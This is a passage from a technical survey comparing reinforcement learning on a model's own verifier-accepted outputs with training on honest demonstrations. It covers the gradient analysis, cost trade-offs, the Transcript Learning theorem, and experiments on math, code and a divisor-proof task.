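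*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on log p(x) and treats ordinary reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to it. The connection runs through pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the identity

∇log p(x) = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most on hard inputs, where a second or tenth attempt still raises the chance of success considerably.

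Training runs have a limited number of samples, so an input may get no accepted output, which leaves nothing to average. *ANCORA* (2026) points out that the average update is therefore multiplied by the chance of at least one acceptance. For the hard input and eight samples, that chance is 7.7%, the same as for the hard pairs in the earlier divisor example. Multiplying by it reduces the factor of 100 to 7.7, as in the third row of the table. *SERA* (2026) finds a similar loss in a version that also uses rejected outputs, and counters it by giving more samples to inputs with low success rates while keeping the total budget the same.

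GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) weights outputs by subtracting the group's mean reward from each output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. According to *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), this multiplies ∇p(x) by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is large both for very hard inputs and for inputs the policy almost always gets right.

It is unclear how much the choice matters in practice. *ANCORA* describes early runs that compared dividing by the mean, which gives the 1/p weighting, with dividing by the standard deviation. The two methods showed no large or consistent difference in final performance, but the runs were not a controlled comparison.

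### What do rejected outputs add?

Methods such as GRPO also lower the probability of outputs that fail. The simplest way is to subtract a *baseline* b from the verdict V, which makes the update (V − b) · ∇log π. With b = p(x), an accepted output gets a weight of 1 − p(x) and a rejected one gets −p(x).

Subtracting a constant b from every reward doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all outputs always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is zero, and so is b times that average. RLVF therefore follows the correct gradient on average, even though rejected outputs contribute nothing to its updates.

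Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the updates. If accepted and rejected outputs have gradients of about the same length, the average squared size of an update, relative to that length squared, is p(x) without a baseline and p(x)(1 − p(x)) with one. The baseline reduces it from 0.9 to 0.09 for the easy input, but only from 0.0100 to 0.0099 for the hard input. Including rejected outputs therefore reduces noise mainly on inputs where they are rare.

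When the policy has fully mastered an input, a baseline of 1 makes every update zero, so the policy doesn't change. RLVF still makes full-sized updates towards whichever valid proof it samples. These updates average to zero at any given moment, but each one makes the sampled proof more likely to appear again. Over time the policy can drift towards a single proof, so training on accepted outputs alone can reduce variety even when the verifier is perfect.

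### Early comparisons on mathematics problems

An early systematic comparison suggested that leaving out failures did little harm. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared expert iteration with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict rewards and limits how far each update can move the policy. Both methods were used to train Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of math word problems. Each round of expert iteration sampled 96 solutions per question, kept the distinct correct ones, and restarted training from the base model.

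| Starting point and test | Model size | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning on worked solutions | 7B | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning on worked solutions | 13B | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| GSM8K, from the pretrained model | 7B | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| GSM8K, from the pretrained model | 13B | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| SVAMP, from the pretrained model | 7B | 6% | 58% | 44% |
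| SVAMP, from the pretrained model | 13B | 5% | 69% | 51% |

The figures are for one answer per question, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. The PPO column shows the version that rewards only a correct final answer.

Expert iteration scored higher than PPO in four of the six rows and a point lower in the other two. In the runs that started from fine-tuned models, it used roughly ten times as many samples as PPO, which needed about 60,000, although both took about a day. On GSM8K, starting from the pretrained model, expert iteration with four samples per question instead of 96 needed about as many samples as PPO and finished a few points lower than it did with 96.

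Havrilla and colleagues tried a third method, in which they labelled solution steps as good or bad, trained the model on both, and then prompted it for good ones. Starting from fine-tuned models, this scored 45% and 51% on GSM8K for the two model sizes, below expert iteration in both cases, so including failures in this form did not help. Results improved when a larger share of the steps in the data were good. The model often continued correctly after a "bad" label, which suggests that it had not learned what the labels meant.

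### Accepted-only training against GRPO

These models are now old, and the comparison did not include GRPO. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared accepted-only training directly with GRPO in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. In each iteration, they drew 1,024 problems from a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems with known answers, and sampled four responses to each. Their accepted-only method is called RAFT. A variant, RAFT++, corrects for how the policy has changed since it generated the batch. It does this using the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to prevent extreme updates.

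The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Trains on rejected outputs? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on one model and 0.8 behind on the other. Correcting for stale data mattered more than using failures, and added 3.8 points on the Qwen model. But RAFT with the correction and no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

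RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 iterations and GRPO eventually overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of its outputs, a measure of their variety, fell much more quickly than under GRPO. Xiong and colleagues conclude that rejected outputs help keep the policy exploring. The drift described above supports this conclusion, as does the finding that a looser upper limit on clipping, which kept entropy higher, also improved RAFT++ late in training.

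Training on wrong responses can also do harm. The REINFORCE runs used a reward of 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. Dropping problems on which all four responses were wrong improved training reward the most, while dropping those with four correct responses did little. A plausible explanation is noise. On a problem the policy almost never solves, the true gradient of p(x) is close to zero, but each wrong response still gets a full-sized update that lowers its probability. GRPO avoids this because when all four responses are wrong, each reward equals the mean and the update is zero.

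That explanation cannot be complete. Subtracting the mean reward also removes the update on all-wrong problems, but Xiong and colleagues found that it did not improve REINFORCE. Their variant that dropped both all-wrong and all-correct problems reached 56.4% and 28.5%, about the same as GRPO.

### A larger gap in 2026

A more recent experiment, reported in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), found a clear advantage for GRPO over filtered fine-tuning. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on generated arithmetic problems that start with a range of integers, filter and transform them, and ask for a single number such as a count or a sum. The filtered fine-tuning runs drew 192 samples per problem from the base model once and trained on the correct ones for several passes, while GRPO sampled from the latest policy at each of its 300 steps. Poor tuning of filtered fine-tuning is unlikely to explain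 the gap, because Chaudhry tried nine settings for it on each set of training problems but used a single existing recipe for GRPO.

| Training problems | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| 73 that the base model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The base model scored 67.3%, so filtered fine-tuning barely changed the result. The guarantee that a better fit raises the acceptance rate applies to random samples, but these scores come from taking the most likely token at each step. On random samples, accuracy rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. Some of that gain may reflect tidier formatting, because a control run that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%.

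Pooling accepted samples in the mixed set left hard problems underrepresented: they made up 34 of the 100 problems but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted samples, or 7.5%. On hard test problems, filtered fine-tuning scored between 23% and 30%, against 29% for the base model, while GRPO scored between 41% and 58%. Chaudhry suggests that capping the number of accepted samples per problem might narrow the gap. A cap probably wouldn't close it, because GRPO was also 8.4 points ahead after training on easy problems alone, where an imbalance between easy and hard problems cannot be the cause.

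Training on old data explains another part of the gap. Three rounds of filtered fine-tuning, with new samples from the latest policy in the second and third, raised the score on the 73-problem set to 70.1%. That closes 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, although this version also trained on more samples. The remaining 7.7 points could come from learning from failures, from drawing new samples 300 times instead of three, from a higher learning rate or from GRPO's larger number of samples on that set. The experiment does not separate these causes.

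Chaudhry also cites Zhu and colleagues (2025), who tested training on successes and failures separately. Penalising only wrong outputs often matched GRPO. Reinforcing only correct outputs improved first-attempt success but lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Failures can evidently provide a useful training signal, even though ignoring them leaves the average gradient unchanged.

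The results of Xiong and Chaudhry are compatible. RAFT++ drew new samples in every iteration from a huge supply of problems, so its updates stayed close to the gradient of the current acceptance rate. Chaudhry's filtered runs made several passes over one set of old samples from at most 100 problems. The small gap for RAFT++ and the large one for Chaudhry's runs fit the idea that accepted-only training works best with fresh data. Neither experiment tested this directly by resampling at every step on Chaudhry's problems and giving each problem equal weight.

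## What does an accepted output cost compared with an honest demonstration?

Nobody has to write an accepted output, but somebody still pays for it. The policy generates every attempt and the verifier checks it, including the attempts that fail. If each attempt passes with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so an accepted output costs

(cost of generating one output + cost of checking it) / p.

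An honest demonstration costs a fixed amount D, whatever the probability p that an attempt is accepted. An accepted output costs the same on average when p equals the cost of one checked attempt divided by D. If a checked attempt costs $0.002 and a demonstration costs $5, that happens when p is 0.0004, or one accepted attempt in 2,500.

| Acceptance rate p | Attempts per accepted output | Cost of an accepted output | Cheaper source |
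|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | $0.01 | sampling |
| 0.01 | 100 | $0.20 | sampling |
| 0.0004 | 2,500 | $5 | equal |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | $20 | demonstration |

The prices are invented, but the break-even point is easy to recompute with other prices. If checking cost another $0.01 per attempt, as it might when other language models act as judges, the break-even acceptance rate would rise from 0.0004 to 0.0024. The comparison leaves out fine-tuning, which costs about the same for either kind of example.

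### Easy and hard inputs have different prices

An average acceptance rate can understate the cost of getting accepted outputs for hard inputs. In the earlier divisor example, the acceptance rate was 41% for the 100 easy pairs and 1% for the 900 hard pairs. An accepted output therefore costs about half a cent for an easy pair and $0.20 for a hard one. Getting one for each of the 1,000 pairs would cost about $180, or $0.18 per pair, compared with the $0.04 implied by the average acceptance rate of 5%.

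It therefore makes sense to decide for each input whether to sample or buy a demonstration. Nobody knows p(x) in advance, but a reasonably good rule is to sample until the failed attempts have cost as much as a demonstration, and then buy one. On average, this costs at most twice as much as the cheaper option would if p(x) were known. With the prices above, the rule allows 2,500 attempts per input.

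The price of an accepted output also changes during training, while the price of a demonstration, D, stays fixed. If the policy's acceptance rate p rises from 0.0001 to 0.2, the price of an accepted output falls from $20 to one cent. An early demonstration can be worth more than the break-even calculation implies, because it also makes later accepted outputs cheaper by raising p.

### One verdict or a target for every token

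As Amit and colleagues point out, a verifier makes a single yes-or-no decision at the end and cannot guide the policy along the way. That decision carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is easy to predict. The average is 0.72 bits at p = 0.2 but only about 0.0015 bits at p = 0.0001, where almost every attempt fails.

A rejection also doesn't show where the mistake is. For the input (212, 159), the output 53 with (1, 1) is wrong by only one sign, but the verifier rejects it just as it would reject random digits. A demonstration gives the correct next token at all nine positions of the answer.

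An accepted output provides a target at every position too, once the policy has found it. The difference lies in how much the policy can learn from the target. We can measure this by the *surprise* of an output y, which is −log₂ π(y | x) bits. For an accepted output, the surprise splits into two parts:

−log₂ π(y | x) = log₂(1/p(x)) + log₂(1/π⁺(y | x)),

where π⁺ is the policy's distribution over accepted outputs. The first part measures how hard it is for the policy to get anything accepted. The second part depends only on which of the valid outputs the source chose. In the running example, the policy gives 53 with (1, −1) a probability of 20% and has an acceptance rate of 25%. The surprise is 2.32 bits, of which 2 bits concern validity and 0.32 concern the choice of proof.

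Sampling rarely returns outputs with very large surprise. If the only valid output has a surprise of 40 bits, the policy needs about a trillion attempts to find it. At $0.002 each, those attempts would cost roughly $2 billion, while a demonstration of the same output would still cost $5.

A demonstration can also include intermediate steps that the verifier never sees, which Amit and colleagues call an *annotation*. For the input (46, 39), the extended Euclidean algorithm computes the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1 before returning the answer 1 with coefficients (−11, 13). The annotated training example contains some of these steps, followed by the proof. When the model is in use, a simple program removes the annotation and passes only the proof to the verifier. A verdict on the finished proof cannot supply the intermediate steps.

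### Where do honest demonstrations come from?

The most direct source of demonstrations is an efficient honest prover, such as the extended Euclidean algorithm for the divisor task. Running that algorithm takes less compute than drawing a single sample from a neural network, so sampling would take more compute even if the verifier accepted every sample.

Other problems have efficient honest provers too. Amit and colleagues point to *doubly efficient* interactive proofs, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster, in nearly linear time in the original construction. A 2008 paper gives such proofs for every problem that a uniform family of polynomial-size, shallow circuits can solve. A 2016 paper gives proofs that take only a constant number of rounds for problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with limited memory. However, a polynomial-time prover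 can still need a lot of computation.

When a problem is hard to solve, a program can sometimes generate the solution first and build the problem from it. Amit and colleagues give an example from cryptography, in which the task is to provide a prime number p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is generally hard, but a program can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. If it isn't, the program tries again. About one in 350 odd numbers with 300 digits is prime, so this may take hundreds of tries, but it requires no factoring.

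The same trick works for the divisor task if we run Euclid's algorithm backwards. For example, we can start with the divisor 53 and choose the quotients 3 and 1. The first quotient gives 3 · 53 = 159, and the second gives 1 · 159 + 53 = 212. These calculations produce the input (212, 159) and every step of its solution.

The weakness of this approach is that the generator determines which problems appear. If the program above only used quotients from 1 to 5, it would never produce the pair (212, 2), which needs a quotient of 106. Amit and colleagues warn that a model may learn the patterns of the construction instead of a general method. They recommend varied generators and tests on inputs outside the training distribution.

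The remaining sources are people and other models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) includes both, along with tree searches written out as text. None of these sources is always right, so the verifier has to check their solutions first. If people are paid $5 per solution and 80% of the solutions pass, an honest demonstration costs $6.25 and the break-even acceptance rate falls to 0.00032. If a larger model costs $0.04 per checked attempt and passes half the time, each demonstration costs $0.08 and the break-even rate rises to 0.025. Checking also skews the training inputs, because problems that the source cannot solve drop out.

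### Why train a model if an honest prover exists?

Even when a program can already solve and prove every input, a trained model can be useful because it can take less compute to run. *Self-proving LLM (contd.)* (Zhao and Kang, 2026) makes this argument in notes on an MIT lecture by Orr Paradise, who co-wrote the original paper. The program, or honest prover, has to handle every possible input, including the hardest, while the model only has to handle the inputs that people usually ask about, which may be easier. Collecting demonstrations and training the model only have to be done once.

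The verifier makes it safe to use a model that sometimes fails, because a user can try the model first and run the honest prover only if the verifier rejects the output. If the verifier accepts 90% of the model's outputs, a checked attempt costs $0.002 and the honest prover costs $1 per input, the average cost is about $0.10 per input instead of $1. If collecting the data and training the model cost $50,000, the savings would cover that after about 56,000 inputs.

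This argument does not apply to the divisor task. For numbers up to 10,000, Euclid's algorithm needs at most about twenty divisions, while a network with 6.3 million parameters performs more than ten million arithmetic operations per token. The task is useful for research because demonstrations are easy to generate, but nobody would use the trained model to compute divisors.

Training a model is more clearly useful when the demonstrations come from a source that cannot answer new questions. The program that constructs primes from chosen factors cannot factor p − 1 for a prime supplied by someone else. A model trained on its examples might learn to, at least for some primes. People can answer new questions, but they are slow and expensive. According to Zhao and Kang, practitioners very rarely generate training data with an honest prover because it is expensive. They usually train on a few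 demonstrations and then switch to the policy's own accepted outputs.

### The Transcript Learning theorem

Amit and colleagues prove a bound on how many honest demonstrations a model needs. In each step of their Transcript Learning algorithm, the program draws an input x and an honest transcript τ for it, and then updates the parameters:

θ ← θ + λ · P(τ) · Σₛ ∇ log π(τₛ | x, τ₁ … τₛ₋₁).

The sum runs over the tokens that the prover sent, and P(τ) is the product of the probabilities that the current policy gives to those tokens. So P(τ) is the probability that the policy would reproduce the whole demonstration when asked the same questions. (The version of the algorithm in Zhao and Kang's notes leaves out the logarithm, which gives a different update.)

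The theorem tracks the *agreement* A(θ), which is the average of P(τ) over inputs and honest transcripts. The factor P(τ) comes from differentiating A, since the gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P. The average update therefore follows the gradient of A exactly. The verifier accepts every honest transcript, so the acceptance rate is at least A. In the running example, the agreement is 0.2, the probability of the honest proof, and the acceptance rate is 0.25.

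The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The source supplies accepted transcripts for inputs drawn from the distribution that the model will face in use.
- The agreement A(θ) is concave, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph.
- Some parameter vector θ* with length below B_Norm has an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
- For every parameter vector and every preceding text, the gradient of a token's log probability has length at most B_Lip.
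- An exchange contains at most C tokens.
- Training starts with all parameters at zero, uses the learning rate λ = B_Norm/(C · B_Lip · √N) and returns the average of the parameters over all N steps.

If N is at least 4 · C² · B_Norm² · B_Lip² / ε², the expected acceptance rate of the returned model is at least 1 − ε. The expectation is over the random training data, so a single run can fall below that rate.

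The proof uses a standard result about stochastic gradient methods. Before multiplication by λ, each update has length at most C · B_Lip, because it sums at most C token gradients and P(τ) is at most 1. For a concave function, the average of the parameters then falls short of the best point by at most B_Norm · C · B_Lip/√N. With the stated N, this bound is ε/2, and the best point itself may fall short by another ε/2.

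Under the bound, shorter proofs require fewer demonstrations, and halving C cuts the number to a quarter. Tightening the accuracy target ε from 10% to 1% requires 100 times as many demonstrations.

The full theorem in the appendix assumes more about θ* than the informal version in the main text. The informal version only requires the verifier to accept the output of θ* with probability at least 1 − ε/2. The full version requires an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2, which is possible only if the source almost always gives the same transcript for the same input and questions. Suppose a source answered (212, 159) with (1, −1) half the time and with (−2, 3) the other half. Even a policy that was always accepted could have an agreement of at most 1/2 on that input. A group of paid people would not meet the requirement, but the extended Euclidean algorithm does because it always returns the same proof.

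### Does the theorem describe real training?

Amit and colleagues acknowledge that concavity does not generally hold for deep neural networks and present it as a simplifying assumption. But their theorem allows every real parameter vector, and a concave function defined on all of them must either be constant or fall without limit in some direction. Agreement is a probability, so it cannot fall below zero and must therefore be constant. Under this assumption, the untrained model already agrees with the source as well as any trained one.

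One can repair this by requiring concavity only for parameter vectors shorter than B_Norm and moving the parameters back whenever they leave that region. The proof then works, but the factor P(τ) leads to another difficulty. At the start of training, the gradient of A has length at most C · B_Lip · A(0), since each update is scaled by P(τ) and the average of P(τ) is A(0). A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

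A(θ*) ≤ A(0) + B_Norm · C · B_Lip · A(0).

Since A(θ*) must be at least 1 − ε/2, it follows that

C · B_Norm · B_Lip ≥ (1 − ε/2 − A(0)) / A(0).

When A(0) is small, the number of demonstrations required by the theorem is therefore at least about 4/(A(0) · ε)².

For the divisor task with ε = 0.1, the theorem requires more than 10⁴⁴ demonstrations, whereas Amit and colleagues trained on about 100 million samples in their experiment. The requirement is so large because a network with all parameters at zero gives every token the same probability, roughly 1 in 210. An answer has at least nine tokens, so A(0) is at most about 10⁻²¹. The bound looks reasonable only if the policy already reproduces many demonstrations at the start. If we measure parameters from a starting policy with an agreement of 0.4, the same calculation gives a minimum of 756 demonstrations, though the theorem may still require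 far more, depending on the constants.

The factor P(τ) also removes most of the advantage of having a demonstration. If an input has only one valid output and the policy gives it a probability of 0.0001, RLVF finds that output once in 10,000 attempts and then makes one full-sized update. Transcript Learning, as analysed, makes an update for every demonstration, but each update is a ten-thousandth of full size. As long as the policy has barely changed, 10,000 demonstrations costing $50,000 would move it about as far as 10,000 checked attempts costing $20.

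Ordinary fine-tuning avoids this problem because it leaves out the factor P(τ), so each demonstration gets a full-sized update even if the policy assigned it a low probability. Amit and colleagues ran their experiment with nanoGPT, a small open-source training program whose standard loss doesn't include this factor.

Leaving out the factor also makes the theory more useful. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss L, the average of −log P(τ), and the acceptance rate is at least exp(−L). A loss of 0.1 per transcript guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 90%. In a simple model where each token's score is a linear function of the parameters, −L is concave, so there is no need to assume concavity. −L can also fall without limit, which removes the contradiction. If some θ* within the allowed length has a loss of at most ε/2, the original proof works with the same N and gives an expected acceptance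 rate of at least exp(−ε), which is slightly above 1 − ε.

For the divisor task, a starting loss of at least 9 · log(210), or about 48, would replace the probability of 10⁻²¹. Repeating the tangent calculation with ε = 0.1 then gives a minimum of about 920,000 demonstrations instead of 10⁴⁴. This is only a lower limit on what the bound would require, and a linear model probably could not learn the task at all. But the comparison shows that the 10⁴⁴ comes from the factor P(τ) rather than from the difficulty of learning from demonstrations.

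Amit and colleagues prove no corresponding bound for RLVF and leave its convergence to future work. If we assumed the acceptance rate was concave, the proof for Transcript Learning would give RLVF the same bound, with N counting attempts instead of demonstrations. That would make RLVF look much more efficient at any starting acceptance rate, since an attempt takes far less effort to produce than a demonstration. We therefore cannot use the theorem to decide which kind of data is more efficient.

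### How much can a model learn from correct answers alone?

Other theoretical work analyzes how much information the data contain, without making assumptions about the shape of the objective. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with many correct answers, any of which is acceptable. The learner sees one correct answer per training question and is never told whether its own answers are correct.

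Fine-tuning on demonstrations is a form of *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the policy that makes the observed answers most probable. Joshi and colleagues show that this works well if the demonstrations come from a policy in a limited set Π of candidates. With m correct demonstrations, the chosen policy's error rate is at most 6 · log(2|Π|/δ)/m with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 1%.

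However, this assumption restricts how the source answers, such as which of several valid proofs it tends to give and how it words them. Joshi and colleagues argue that it is more natural to restrict the rule that determines which answers are correct. They show that maximum likelihood can fail even with only two possible rules.

In the paper's first example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Only 0 is correct under the true rule, so every demonstration answers 0. A second possible rule accepts both answers. The learner considers every policy that gives only correct answers under at least one of these rules. One such policy answers 0 on all the training questions and 1 on every new question. It fits the demonstrations perfectly, so maximum likelihood doesn't favour a better policy over it. If almost all test questions are new, the learner's accuracy can be close to zero however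 many demonstrations it trains on. A real network would probably keep answering 0, but that depends on how networks generalise, not on maximum likelihood itself.

Maximum likelihood can still fail if each rule is allowed just one policy, which picks uniformly among the answers the rule accepts. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers. The true rule accepts 101 of them and the false rule accepts 100, with only one answer in common. If the source always gives the common answer, the false rule's policy gives it a probability of 1/100 and the true rule's policy gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the false rule, whose policy is right 1% of the time.

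Joshi and colleagues describe a learner that avoids both failures. It gives every candidate rule an equal weight at first and answers each question with the answer that has the most total weight behind it. It then sees a demonstration and updates the weights:

- If a rule calls the demonstrated answer wrong, its weight drops to zero.
- If a rule accepts the demonstrated answer but calls the learner's own answer wrong, its weight doubles.
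- All other weights stay the same.

The learner always picks the answer with the most weight behind it, so the rules whose weights double never outweigh those that drop to zero, and the total weight never increases. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule. After M mistakes that weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total, the number of rules. A learner with a million candidate rules therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, even though it never finds out which of its answers were wrong.

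This learner is theoretical. It must keep a weight for every rule and search through all possible answers, which is impossible when each possible setting of a neural network is a separate rule.

With a verifier, the rule for correctness is known. In the first example, checking the answer 1 once would show that it is wrong. With only one candidate rule, the learner has a mistake bound of zero and needs no demonstrations. It still has to find an answer that the rule accepts, but this theory does not count that work. In expert iteration, that search takes 1/p attempts. So when a sound verifier is available, demonstrations are valuable mainly because they spare the policy that search.

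### Imperfect demonstrations and several answers

Honest demonstrations are correct by definition, but a source without a reliable verifier may make mistakes. If a model that gives one answer may be less accurate than its source by at most ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations when the source is always right, but up to 1/ε² when it is not.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that the number of demonstrations needed falls back to the order of 1/ε if the learner may give two or more answers to each test question and only the best one counts. The training data still contain one answer per question. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number from 10,000 to 100.

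Suppose there are two possible answers, a and b, and the source gives the right one slightly more than half the time. A learner that can give only one answer must work out which one the source gives more often, and detecting a small difference takes many examples. If the learner can give two answers, it doesn't need to detect the difference, because it can give both.

A larger number of answers k also helps when the number of candidate rules N is large, because it reduces the part of the requirement that depends on N from log N to log N/log k. This second gain can disappear if the same policy has to do well under every candidate rule at once, but the first gain remains.

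These results apply to tasks with a verifier, because the verifier can pick out the right answer from several. If the verifier is also available during training, it can remove the wrong demonstrations. The remaining ones are always correct, so even a learner that gives one answer needs only on the order of 1/ε of them. Each one costs more, though. When only 80% of the paid solutions pass, the cost of each accepted solution rises from $5 to $6.25.

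### When do labelled samples beat expert solutions?

Setlur and colleagues compare two learners. One receives only n correct solutions from an expert, and the other receives only n samples from the starting policy, each labelled with its reward. The reward depends on speed as well as correctness. Each solution has a budget of H tokens and earns one point for each token left in the budget after it finds the correct answer. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, a solution that finds the answer after 3,000 scores about 7,000.

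They prove that when the expert's solutions vary widely in how quickly they find the answer, the learner with expert solutions can fall short of the expert by on the order of H/√n, whatever method it uses. A learner that only copies cannot distinguish the useful parts of a long solution from the detours. The learner with labelled samples falls short by at most about H/(c · n), ignoring constants and logarithms.

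Here c is a lower bound, across all problems, on the probability that the reward of a sample from the starting policy exceeds the policy's average on that problem by a certain margin. The margin grows with the spread of the rewards and with how far the expert may differ from the starting policy.

With H = n = 10,000, the shortfall is about 100 points for expert solutions and 1/c points for labelled samples, so labelled samples do better if c is above 0.01. Their shortfall is about 2 points at c = 0.5, but could be as large as 1,000 at c = 0.001. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage only when the starting policy produces good solutions fairly often on every problem. This matches the simple cost model, in which each accepted output takes more samples as p approaches zero.

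Setlur and colleagues count fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions, the method used in STaR, as copying an expert, so a single round of filtered fine-tuning belongs with the weaker method. This result therefore doesn't prove that accepted outputs are better training data than demonstrations. The stronger learner in Setlur and colleagues' analysis uses the labels of both good and bad samples to learn what earns a reward, then chooses a policy that does well under every reward function that fits those labels. Like the analysis by Joshi and colleagues, theirs does not count the computation needed to find this policy.

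The comparison also gives both learners the same number of examples rather than the same budget. At the prices used earlier, one $5 expert solution costs as much as 2,500 labelled samples. With equal budgets, the learner with labelled samples would have far more data and could keep its advantage at a much smaller c.

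## What do experiments find when the two kinds of data are compared?

Accepted outputs and honest demonstrations usually differ in more than who produced them. A policy can produce many accepted outputs for one input, while a human source usually gives one solution. The policy's outputs also cover only the inputs it can already solve, while a good source covers hard ones too. An experiment that changes the author, the amount of data and the inputs all at once can show which dataset worked better, but not which of those changes made the difference.

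### Results on the divisor task

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on the divisor task alone. They drew both numbers from a log-uniform distribution, so numbers from 10 to 100 came up about as often as numbers from 1,000 to 10,000. A baseline network learned to write only the divisor, and the others also had to write a proof. They tested the networks on 1,000 pairs that were not in the training data.

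| Training | Correct divisor | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Divisor only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Every network almost always found the right divisor, so the differences come from the proofs. After plain Transcript Learning, 38.5% of the outputs had the right divisor but an invalid proof.

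Transcript Learning took 100,000 parameter updates with 1,024 transcripts each, or about 100 million transcripts including repeats. The paper's appendix gives a dataset size of about 10 million transcripts, which would mean the network trained on each one about ten times, but the main text gives a size of about one million. Training runs of this length took about 75 minutes on a single graphics processor.

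RLVF was far slower, taking four million updates over a month and four days. At 2,048 outputs per update, the policy generated about 8 billion outputs, 80 times the number of transcripts used in Transcript Learning. RLVF started from a weaker model than the one in the second row of the table. The paper gives two figures for the starting model's acceptance rate, 40% and 48%, and two for the final rate, 78.3% and 79.3%, so the gain was between about 30 and 39 points.

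This run shows that a policy can improve a great deal without any further demonstrations. We can't conclude from it that accepted outputs teach more than transcripts, because Transcript Learning didn't get another four million updates. There was also only one RLVF run, so we can't tell how much of its slowness came from settings such as the learning rate.

### What do the annotations add?

The annotations described earlier are steps of the extended Euclidean algorithm, each with a remainder, a coefficient and a quotient. For (212, 159), the steps are (212, 1, 1) and (159, 0, 3), followed by the proof (1, −1). Amit and colleagues included only the first T steps and varied T between runs. Each step adds 9 to 12 tokens to an answer that is about nine tokens long without annotations.

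The acceptance rate rose as T increased. For every T, it was also higher than the share of pairs that need at most T steps, which Amit and colleagues estimated from 100,000 random pairs. A network that had only learned to carry out the steps it had seen written out would fail on every pair that needs more than T steps, so its acceptance rate could not exceed that share. The trained networks must therefore have learned to complete some proofs without writing out every step.

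Annotations did not help the networks find the divisor, probably because the networks have to write it first, before any of the steps.

The annotated and plain runs used the same source, the same number of updates and pairs from the same distribution, but their acceptance rates differed by almost 36 points. The content of a demonstration can therefore matter as much as who wrote it. How the numbers were written mattered much less. In a separate test of 68 number bases, those with more distinct prime factors gave better results, but only by a few points.

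Accepted outputs can contain intermediate steps too, if the policy has already learned to write them. Amit and colleagues note that RLVF extends naturally to annotated transcripts, but they do not report an RLVF run that starts from a model trained on them.

### ReST-EM and human-written solutions

The best-known comparison with human data is *Beyond Human Data* (2023), in which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues trained several sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model, on two benchmarks. MATH has 7,500 training problems from mathematics competitions, and a program checks each final answer against a stored one. The introductory part of APPS has 2,342 programming problems, and test cases check the code.

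ReST-EM follows the batch loop and restarts training from the base model in each round. The policy generated 32 solutions for each MATH problem and 64 for each APPS problem, and the program kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem.

On both benchmarks, models trained on their own solutions scored substantially higher than models trained on human-written ones, especially PaLM 2-L, the largest model. Singh and colleagues report gains on MATH of 5.94 points for PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for PaLM 2-L, and gains on APPS of 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S* and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. It is unclear from the text whether these gains are over the base model or over the model trained on human solutions.

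More rounds did not always help. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but on MATH most of the improvement on test problems came in the first round. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round, and so did the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether several rounds are better than one large round. On MATH, PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with the same total number of samples as the three rounds, three times as many per problem, reached 40.3%. Sampling from an improved policy therefore seems to have added only 1.6 points. In another test, accuracy dropped slightly when the number of training questions rose from 2,000 to 4,000, which they take as a sign of random variation between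 runs.

### One solution per question

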